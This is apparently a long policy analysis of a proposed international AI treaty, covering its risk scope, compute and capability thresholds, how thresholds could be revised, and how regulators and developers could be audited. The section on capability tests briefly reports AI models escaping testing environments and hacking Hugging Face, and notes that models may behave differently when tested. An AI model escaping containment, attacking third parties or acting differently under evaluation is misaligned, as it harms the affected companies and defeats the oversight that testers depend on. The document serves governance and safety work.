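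How much a treaty would preserve the current lead of the United States and China depends on its design. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, current AI applications could stay in use but nobody could train much larger systems, so the two countries would keep most of their advantage. Under a licensing system, a newcomer could still catch up after paying for the required safety work and winning approval. Stauffacher answers that his rules would be neutral because they would depend on what a system can do, not on who built it. That is true, but neutral rules can still favour whoever passed the threshold before the rules existed.

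There is also a safety argument for covering a broad range of risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares earlier overviews of the subject, and their categories differ widely. One includes overreliance on AI and another includes societal harms, neither of which appears in the table above. The experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* call for international coordination on "structural risks", which usually means dangers that arise from how AI reshapes society rather than from a single accident or attacker.

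The framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would be a compromise, since its safety protocol could stay narrow while other protocols covered the sharing of benefits. A core group of states could adopt the safety protocol first and extend it to all other states later. But the leading countries might ratify that protocol and neglect the others.

### Access in exchange for restraint

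Stauffacher proposes a single bargain in which states accept limits on dangerous AI and receive help with useful AI. He suggests three kinds of help. Countries could adapt existing open models to their own languages, laws and farming conditions, which costs far less than training a frontier model. Neighbours could share regional computing centres. Development banks could pay for open models that anyone may use, such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose makers have published its weights, training data and methods.

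The model for this exchange is Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. Under the article, members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it.

The promise led to real help. According to the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western NPT members, 146 IAEA member states have taken part in the agency's technical cooperation, including 35 of the least developed countries. The treaty has 191 parties, although states also had security reasons for joining.

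Many recipients still think the suppliers have withheld too much. In *Safeguards* (April 2025), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT called on suppliers to stop restricting nuclear transfers to members that accept full inspections. It also asked the IAEA to balance promoting nuclear energy with verifying its peaceful use. Stauffacher says much of the Global South thinks the bargain has under-delivered, and concludes that access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

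Members also never settled which technology the right covers. Enrichment plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and Iran has long claimed a right to enrich uranium. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, Russia's delegate said that the treaty sets no limit on the level of enrichment (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). The conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), arguments over Iran were the immediate cause, so the failure was not mainly about Article IV.

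An AI bargain would have the same ambiguity unless its drafters removed it. A model that helps a hospital design treatments may also help someone design a pathogen, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The treaty would therefore have to specify which models its members will share, who will pay and by when, and which capabilities they may withhold. If it didn't specify what members may withhold, any refusal to share could become a dispute about discrimination.

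The Strategic Foresight Group proposes that importing countries set safety conditions for any AI system sold in their markets, through procurement rules, certification or compulsory insurance. It calls this demand-side governance. This approach could work for Brazil or India, where developers want to sell. A small, poor country has far less to bargain with, unless it joins with other countries.

### What keeps a mandate narrow

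Even if the founding treaty lists only a few risks, the body could have a broad remit, because courts accept that members can give an organisation some powers without writing them down.

The leading case followed the 1948 murder of Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, and attacks on other UN staff. The General Assembly asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a responsible state, both for its own losses and on behalf of the victims. The UN Charter does not expressly give it this power, but the International Court of Justice found in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that the UN had it. The court held that an organisation has the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties". It reasoned that the UN could not work effectively if 58 foreign ministries had to act together whenever it had a claim.

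Lawyers call these implied powers. How far they reach depends on an organisation's purpose, and "preventing catastrophic AI risk" is a very broad one. A secretariat could plausibly argue that this purpose requires it to run its own tests, publish warnings or demand information from developers, even if the treaty mentioned none of these. People can also disagree about what counts as necessary. In the 1949 case, Judge Hackworth denied any implied power to bring claims for the victims (*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, 1949).

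The court was stricter about subject matter. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The International Court of Justice (1996) refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, ending with "all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", but the court found that even this did not cover the legality of weapons. It reasoned that the WHO would have to treat the same injuries whether or not the weapons were lawful, and that disarmament was a matter for the UN itself. On the same day, the court did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly.

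Judge Weeramantry, dissenting, argued that prevention is part of any health authority's work and that nuclear weapons were the greatest man-made threat to health, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. Officials at an AI body could use the same reasoning to claim authority over almost any problem that AI makes worse. The majority's ruling would be a useful precedent against them, but it came three years after the WHO's request, and the court rules only when someone entitled to request a ruling does so. The judges also consider how members have applied a treaty in practice, so the mandate can grow without an amendment if governments tolerate a wider role for long enough.

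Drafters who want firm limits should therefore write them into the treaty. In the 1996 opinion, the court quoted an older ruling that the commission managing the Danube could exercise its functions "to their full extent" where its statute imposed no restrictions. An AI treaty could contain a closed list of covered risks, a list of excluded subjects such as political speech, and a rule that members must formally agree to add new risks. A closed list will omit dangers that nobody has foreseen, so the procedure for adding them must be usable.

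The treaty should also say whether voluntary measures may become compulsory. The non-aligned states have told the IAEA that voluntary measures must not become compulsory, and have warned it against acting beyond its legal powers. Stauffacher's middle layer raises the same concern, because a voluntary form for reporting incidents could later become the basis of a legal duty.

### Four borderline cases

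A risk belongs in the treaty's binding core only if the harm would be too large and mobile for one government to contain, and if inspecting frontier models or data centres could help prevent it.

**Election manipulation** may meet the condition on scale, since foreign campaigns cross borders and could become very persuasive. The Compact includes manipulation for that reason. But much of it needs only cheap, ordinary models, and stopping it would require the body to decide which political messages are illegitimate. Some members would use that power against their opponents. The body could instead leave election law to each country and test whether a frontier model is unusually good at deceiving or persuading people, which also matters for loss of control.

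**Mass unemployment** could harm more people than many cyberattacks, but an inspector would find nothing wrong, because companies would be using AI as they intended. Most of the remedies are taxes, welfare and training, which governments control at home. However, a country whose call centres close cannot tax the foreign company whose model replaced them. That is a good reason to add a benefit-sharing protocol, but not to widen the inspectors' mandate.

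**Autonomous weapons** are harder to place. Stauffacher includes military misuse in his core but leaves military operations and targeting to a separate process alongside the existing UN talks on such weapons. A separate process makes sense for the weapons themselves, because a drone that chooses its own targets may run on a model too small for any frontier threshold to catch. But the core should cover all frontier training, including by militaries, because otherwise a government could move a prohibited training run into its defence ministry.

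**Concentration of power** meets the condition on scale better than any other risk, but it is also the hardest to inspect for. A government or company with far better AI than everyone else might seize control of a country, or dominate many, and keep that control permanently. This danger is not on any of the three lists in the table. Inspectors could check whether one person can secretly alter a frontier model or use it without oversight, but they could hardly judge whether a member government has become too powerful, since that government would help choose their director and pay their salaries. A body able to stop every rival AI project would itself be a concentration of power, so the drafters have to address this risk mainly by limiting the powers of the body and its strongest members.

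## What should bring an AI system under the treaty?

Once drafters have settled which risks the treaty covers, they need a trigger, a condition that brings a model, a developer or a data centre under a treaty obligation. A developer must be able to apply the trigger to its own project. A rule about "models that could cause a catastrophe" would be little use on the day training starts, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The trigger could be based on the compute used in training, the model's measured capabilities, a combination of the two, or facts about the company or data centre behind the model.

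California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law applies, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but it does well by these standards, and an inspector who sees the training logs can check a developer's figure.

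### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). California's SB 53 also uses 10^26. According to the National Law Review, anyone who trains a model above that threshold must publish a transparency report when deploying it.

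The limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI are much lower. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval above 10^22, and limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

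The drafters chose 10^24 because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025, and leaves some margin for better ones. It is slightly below what models near the state of the art needed in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3×10^24. The drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly if anyone could predict it before training. They also point out that numerical caps prevent arguments over vague language. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons rather than to "small" ones.

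| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it | Would it cover a new model just under 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitored threshold | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues, strict threshold | 10^24 | Ban | Yes |
| Miotti | 10^24 | Ban | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Yes |
| Belfield | About 10^26 | Examination by national regulators | No |
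| US executive order (rescinded) | 10^26 | Report to the government | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency report | No |
| Stauffacher | 10^26 to 10^27, plus demonstrated capability | Binding international rules | No |

A treaty that limits the number of computing operations must define how to count them. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and they work faster at lower precision. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would count its actual operations or the equivalent number at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. The count would also include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Otherwise, developers could move work into that stage to stay under the limit.

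### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The effect on a fixed threshold is easy to calculate:

*compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t*

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a dangerous capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need only 10^26 FLOP in about 15 months. After that, somebody could build it without crossing a 10^26 threshold. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year, which would give drafters more time.

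| Compute needed for the same capability | If efficiency improves threefold a year | If it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Today | Today |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 months | 31 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 75 months | 46 months |

These are averages, and progress is uneven. By one estimate that the MIRI drafters cite, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance that large could make a threshold obsolete before anyone had scheduled a review.

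A disclosure in December 2026 showed that this had already begun to happen. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, whose source was Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Every threshold at 10^26 or above (Belfield's, California's, the rescinded American order's and all of Stauffacher's range) would have missed those models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would have caught the larger ones, though Anthropic has not said how many there were. The 10^24 limits would very probably have caught them all.

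In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26. The point about capabilities is fair, but Nesov had previously guessed 3×10^26 for a family of Claude models that now seems to have used less than 10^26. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, the body could not rely on public estimates, and its inspectors would need the developer's own records.

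The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, but that brings in more harmless models. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs. He argued that it could burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs. The strength of his objection depends on what the threshold triggers. A small company can file a notice, but it may not survive a year-long licensing process or a ban.

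### Why not measure the model's training loss?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure intermediate between compute and capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, AI companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

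Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient method as well as when it buys more chips. But it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the improvement in models. According to Anthropic's figures, its older models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points below it.

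Those comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text. Even so, a treaty that limited loss alone would miss models that became dangerous later in training. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. A body could still ask for loss figures as an early warning, because they help forecast how strong a model will be.

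### How a dangerous-capability test works

A capability threshold covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, testers choose a core sequence of steps in a biological weapons attack and turn it into a safe simulation. They ask people without specialist training to carry it out, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The difference, which researchers call uplift, is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

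The developer, or a regulator, should decide how much uplift is too much before testing a system, because that makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. Several companies already do something similar in their safety frameworks, which name capabilities that would create intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills build and use a biological or chemical weapon.

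Basing a threshold on a general capability score would be much harder. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI works like Celsius, on which each degree represents the same increase in temperature. A ten-point rise on one index may be a bigger change than a ten-point rise on another, or than the previous ten points on the same index. A treaty clause that applied "above 150 points" would therefore have little meaning. This objection applies less to uplift tests, since negotiators can sensibly debate whether a novice's chance of success should be allowed to double.

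Toh and Jain compare three options for who runs the test. Developers can assess their own models, which is fast but gives outsiders little assurance. Governments can write thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify models against published criteria. This option also suits a treaty, because the international body could approve the testers without employing all of them. California has passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

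Testing an AI system just before public release is too late for some of the risks on the treaty's list. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent escapes from testing environments and recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under the MIRI draft, the technical staff could request copies of a partly trained model, examine them and pause training if they found something worrying.

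Testing also has to continue after release if the weights are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. The original model might pass a test that the altered copy would fail, and nobody would have to test the copy. For open models, testers should try to remove the safeguards themselves and test the result.

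A test result has no legal effect unless the treaty gives it one. The EU's approach is a useful example. When a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, its developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, and evidence about the model's capabilities can decide the outcome.

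A treaty could use test results in the same way. Each clause would need to name the test, the approved testers, the result that counts as a failure, the time allowed for an appeal, and what the developer must do in the meantime. The last item matters most because a company could otherwise gain months by disputing the test method. Toh and Jain would put a model provisionally in the next stricter tier until its developer supplied the missing safety evidence.

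### False alarms and misses

Any test can miss dangerous models or flag safe ones, and unless drafters find a better test, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose the body examines 100 models, two of which are dangerous, with a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. That would be excellent by current standards. The test would still flag about five safe models, more than twice the number of dangerous ones, and would have roughly a one-in-five chance of missing at least one dangerous model.

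A false alarm delays the developer and costs it money, and may deprive patients or businesses of something useful. If alarms were frequent, governments would stop believing them. Missing a dangerous model could do far more harm, especially if its weights are public. MIRI's draft therefore sets its threshold conservatively, although it would let the technical staff make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

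That imbalance is a reason to make the first test sensitive, but only if failing it leads to a closer examination. If one failed test led straight to a ban, developers would dispute every result, and the body would come under pressure to make the test easier to pass.

### How reliable are the tests?

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If novices build a working simulation with a model's help, the model has the capability, but if they fail, the model may lack it or the testers may have used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A model may also behave differently when tested, as Rost pointed out. Any trigger that depends on good test results will have this problem to some degree.

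Recent outside reviews of Anthropic show some of the practical difficulties, though they examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research rather than weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

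METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Much of Anthropic's argument depended on tests and monitoring that the public could not see. If such a report triggered a treaty obligation, China would have to trust an American company's private tests, or at least the evaluator who had seen them. A rival government is unlikely to accept that unless the treaty body's staff can examine the evidence in confidence.

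The available measures of AI progress do not always show the same rate of improvement. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, but measured capabilities have not sped up to match. Researchers do not yet agree on why. A legal threshold based on pretraining loss would have given a different impression of how fast the danger was growing than one based on capabilities.

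Capability tests are still useful. A model that passes a hard test of biological uplift should attract attention whatever its training compute, and a compute count would not reveal that capability. But a test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence, and the treaty should not exempt a developer from all its other obligations because of such a result.

### Properties of the company or data centre

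Drafters can avoid some of these problems by regulating the developer instead of each model. SB 53 does this in part: anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", and the heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A company that has crossed the compute threshold once remains a frontier developer even if its next model is smaller, so some obligations could cover efficient models that a per-model threshold would miss.

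Revenue works well as a test for which American companies to regulate, but it would work badly in a treaty, because a military laboratory has no revenue and a new company may have very little before it releases its first powerful model. An international rule would be better based on a developer's access to chips, past models and current research.

One possible measure is how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report this, along with how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Its own models supplied the ratings, so an inspector would want an independent method. Still, a rise that large in six months is a warning that inspectors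 would not get from the compute or score of the latest released model. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

The MIRI draft's 16-chip rule is a hardware trigger that requires larger groups of chips to be kept in monitored facilities. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections or work together on the same task, so an owner could not avoid the rule by splitting them between two rooms. The compliance audit covers how inspectors would find and count the chips.

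Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach its ban at 10^24, so breaking the ban on unmonitored hardware would be slow. Improvements in training efficiency would weaken both this protection and the compute threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after two years a model equivalent to one trained with 10^24 FLOP today would need only a thirty-sixth as much compute, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 20 days.

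### Combining the triggers

The effect of a combined trigger depends largely on whether its drafters join the conditions with "and" or "or". Stauffacher uses "and", so the binding rules would apply only to a system that passes the compute threshold and also shows capability well beyond the earlier state of the art. That keeps the treaty narrow and more acceptable to governments. But it would exempt an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even if it had failed every safety test. It might also exempt a second company's copy of a dangerous model, because the copy would no longer be beyond the state of the art. Stauffacher recognises that compute is becoming a weaker proxy and wants the threshold reviewed regularly.

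Toh and Jain would rate a system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and a mixture of its purpose and safety record, then apply the strictest tier that any one of these indicates. A model that can acquire resources or change its own deployment could therefore be placed in the top tier even if its test scores were modest. Compute could raise a model's tier but not lower it. This approach catches far more of the dangerous cases, but it requires more testing and leads to more disputes about the ratings.

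A treaty would probably work best if it used compute and chips to determine who must report, and capability to determine what happens next. Anyone planning a training run above a fairly low threshold, perhaps 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, would notify the body and submit to tests, as would any developer that had previously built a frontier model. The body could also require tests of a smaller model if there were credible evidence that it had a dangerous capability. The test results would determine any heavier duties. Training runs above a second, much higher compute threshold could still need advance approval, because a test after training cannot help if the danger begins during it.

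This would not satisfy the MIRI drafters, who think nobody can safely find out what models far above their limit will do. If they are right, testing frontier models is itself dangerous and only a hard cap will work, but a 10^24 cap would forbid many harmless models if they are wrong. The choice therefore depends mostly on how likely the treaty's drafters think it is that a model could become uncontrollable before its testers notice.

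### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

Any numerical thresholds the negotiators choose will soon need revision. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which took two months in early 2026, added about eight points on Anthropic's version of the index. The same gain had previously taken about six months. If national parliaments had to ratify every change to the thresholds, the treaty would always regulate an earlier generation of models.

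In the MIRI draft, the technical staff would propose new thresholds through their director-general, and any member of the Executive Council could veto them. The director-general could also make urgent changes for thirty days. The staff would know what a given amount of compute could now achieve, because they would monitor all training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and test the resulting models. However, either the United States or China could use the veto to keep an outdated threshold in place.

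Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the lists of chemicals is approved if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. Members first amended the lists in November 2019, when they added the Novichok agents and another family of nerve agents to Schedule 1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one set of changes, and Russia proposed another. Members adopted both by consensus, even though Western governments blamed Russia for a Novichok attack in England in 2018.

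This is encouraging evidence that rivals can update a technical list, but the pace would be too slow for AI. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the March 2018 attack. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall more than fiftyfold in that time.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave governments a stronger tool. Its members can use an "adjustment" to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and needs no ratification. But to add a new chemical, members must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify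 it.

That division would suit an AI treaty. Members could tighten an existing compute limit or update an approved test by adjustment, while a new category of risk would need their individual consent. Governments would know that a technical revision could not extend the body's mandate to, say, political speech. But adjustment is also slow. Members of the Montreal Protocol must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that votes on it, and it normally takes effect six months after they receive notice of the decision. An AI threshold could be wrong by another factor of six by then.

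Drafters could shorten those periods, or they could make thresholds tighten by default. A reporting threshold might fall by a factor of six each year unless members voted to stop it, just as an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI conduct regular reviews, and the panel could advise members when the schedule was too fast or too slow. Raising a limit because the risk had fallen should require a separate decision based on different evidence.

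If the reporting threshold fell on an automatic schedule, it would eventually cover university projects and small businesses. Scher and colleagues take this problem seriously enough to propose restricting research into more efficient algorithms. They argue that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise become dangerous one day. A treaty without such restrictions would need a lower limit on the reporting threshold and some other way to deal with the most efficient small models.

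## How would compliance be audited?

Once a developer or data centre falls under the treaty, the body has to check whether the member state's regulator works, meaning that it has a law, trained staff and the will to use them. It also has to check whether each developer's models, security and management are adequate. International organisations have audited national regulators for decades, mainly in aviation and finance. Audits of AI developers are much newer and have mostly been voluntary.

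### How aviation auditors score a government

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits the governments responsible for inspecting airlines rather than inspecting airlines itself. Its audits have covered 187 states since 1999, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026).

The method and recent scores appear in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*. Between 2022 and 2024, auditors used a standard list of 790 questions on subjects such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. They mark an answer satisfactory only if the state can produce evidence for it. The state's score is a simple percentage:

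*effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100*

Every unsatisfactory answer becomes a finding. The state has to fix the problem, and ICAO closes the finding only after checking the new evidence, sometimes by sending another team. Anyone can compare states' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page.

ICAO's audit process can work well. Nigeria's score rose from 70% in a 2023 audit to 91% after a follow-up mission in April 2026 (African Pilot, 2026). The average across 159 states rose more slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Scores rose by an average of 21 points in 50 repeat audits and fell by an average of 15 points in 39 others. Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, so nobody can say how much the audits contributed.

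States score an average of 78% for having an aviation law, 63% for monitoring the companies they license, and 57% for resolving the safety problems they find. They are evidently better at writing rules than at enforcing them, so an AI audit that checked only whether a country had passed a law would miss failures of enforcement.

ICAO also depends on states letting its auditors in on time. ICAO (2025) reports that from 2022 to 2024, governments postponed ten activities in the safety programme and 34 in a separate aviation security programme, often too late for ICAO to send the team elsewhere. At the end of 2024, nine "significant safety concerns", ICAO's most serious kind of finding, remained open in six states, including Russia. An AI treaty could discourage delay by treating a postponed audit as a failed one unless the state had a good reason.

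Infrequent audits would be a bigger problem for AI than for aviation. ICAO carried out about 40 audits in those three years, and at that rate reaching every member would take around fourteen years. Its officials are now considering time limits on old results. Few countries host frontier developers, so an AI body could audit those countries' regulators every year and visit other members less often.

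### How the financial grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, checks compliance through peer review. In a mutual evaluation, experts from several countries examine another country's laws and assess whether they produce results, such as convictions and seized assets. Belgium and Malaysia were the first members to go through a new round of evaluations, which FATF (2025) describes as more time-bound and more focused on results.

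FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on what is commonly called the grey list. The country has then committed to fix them by agreed dates and faces closer monitoring until it does (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa completed their plans and left the list in October 2025. FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026). Algeria and Namibia left in June after successful on-site visits (FATF, 2026).

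The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot fine anyone, but its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring matters because banks and regulators elsewhere act on it. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, for example, tells businesses in *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) to keep up to date with the list. Six countries left the list in under a year, which suggests that governments will work hard to get off it. It is harder to tell whether money laundering falls as a result.

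An AI body could publish a similar list, and chip suppliers could demand extra checks before selling to the countries on it. That would put real pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

ICAO and FATF both assume that a government wants its regulator to succeed, which would be false in the hardest AI cases. A government could run an excellent regulator for private companies while secretly training a prohibited model in a military data centre, and neither organisation's methods would expose the training. Auditing the regulator therefore cannot replace checks on the developers and their chips.

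### Three audits of a developer

The three audits in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose cover a developer's models, information security and governance.

National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would audit the models at intervals during development and at the end. They would test for dangerous capabilities and try to break the safeguards. They would also have more access than ordinary users. With the fullest access, testers can examine a model's weights and internal activity and retrain it. The auditors could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

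The security audit would check whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could steal the model's weights, source code or training data. The governance audit would look at how the company assesses risks, who can stop a project, and whether staff follow the written procedures. The IAEA assesses the safety culture of nuclear plants in a similar way, by reading documents and interviewing employees. Accredited private firms could carry out both audits, because other high-risk industries already use such audits and they usually involve fewer secrets than testing a model.

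This arrangement gives the institutes a lot of power, since their verdict could pause a project. Yet Britain's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Its staff would have to judge from incomplete evidence, probably while the developer and several ministers waited for a decision.

### Can the auditors be independent and competent?

A national institute belongs to a government that may badly want its own companies to win. Scholefield and colleagues expect that some institutes will have clearance to examine only models built in their own country, so members would have to accept one another's results. The British and American institutes have tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, but they are allies. The United States seems unlikely to accept a Chinese institute's results for a Chinese model, and China seems unlikely to accept an American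 institute's results for an American one. Joint teams with testers from a third country would help, as would giving the body's staff the right to watch the tests.

Private auditors have a different conflict of interest if the company they examine also chooses and pays them. Scholefield and colleagues recommend accreditation, which the body could withdraw from a careless auditor. A stronger remedy would be for the body to assign auditors itself and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, so that no company could choose a lenient auditor.

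The body could become dependent on the states it audits. ICAO says its audit programmes increasingly rely on voluntary funding and on experts lent by governments, including long-term staff from China and the United States. That may be tolerable in aviation, because most governments want flights to be safe. An AI body that borrowed inspectors from the two countries it most needed to inspect would struggle to convince anyone that they were neutral, so it needs a guaranteed budget and its own permanent staff.

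Even independent auditors may not understand the models well enough. Some developers argue that they can get better performance out of their own models than outsiders can. Developers can also pay staff far more than a public body can. Aviation has a milder version of this problem, since states average only 63% for having qualified technical staff. That score has risen by nearly 15 points in ten years, more than for any other element of oversight, so training seems to work, but slowly. In 2026 ICAO used case studies to teach more than 110 auditors to distinguish procedures that people follow from those that exist only on paper.

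Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes for countries that lack their own experts. Staff seconded from universities and testing companies could fill some of the gaps, with a waiting period before anyone audits a former employer. These measures would not make audits fully reliable soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a scheme by Brundage and others that ranks AI audits in four levels of assurance. The highest level, which aims to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

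### Is the declaration correct?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The body has to confirm that what a state declares is true and that the state has left nothing out. Nuclear inspectors have found it much easier to check declared material than to detect undeclared sites, and AI inspectors probably would too.

The simplest check is to visit the data centre and count the chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as well established and highly effective, though expensive. They wrote mainly for American export-control officials but expect the methods to be useful for international agreements too.

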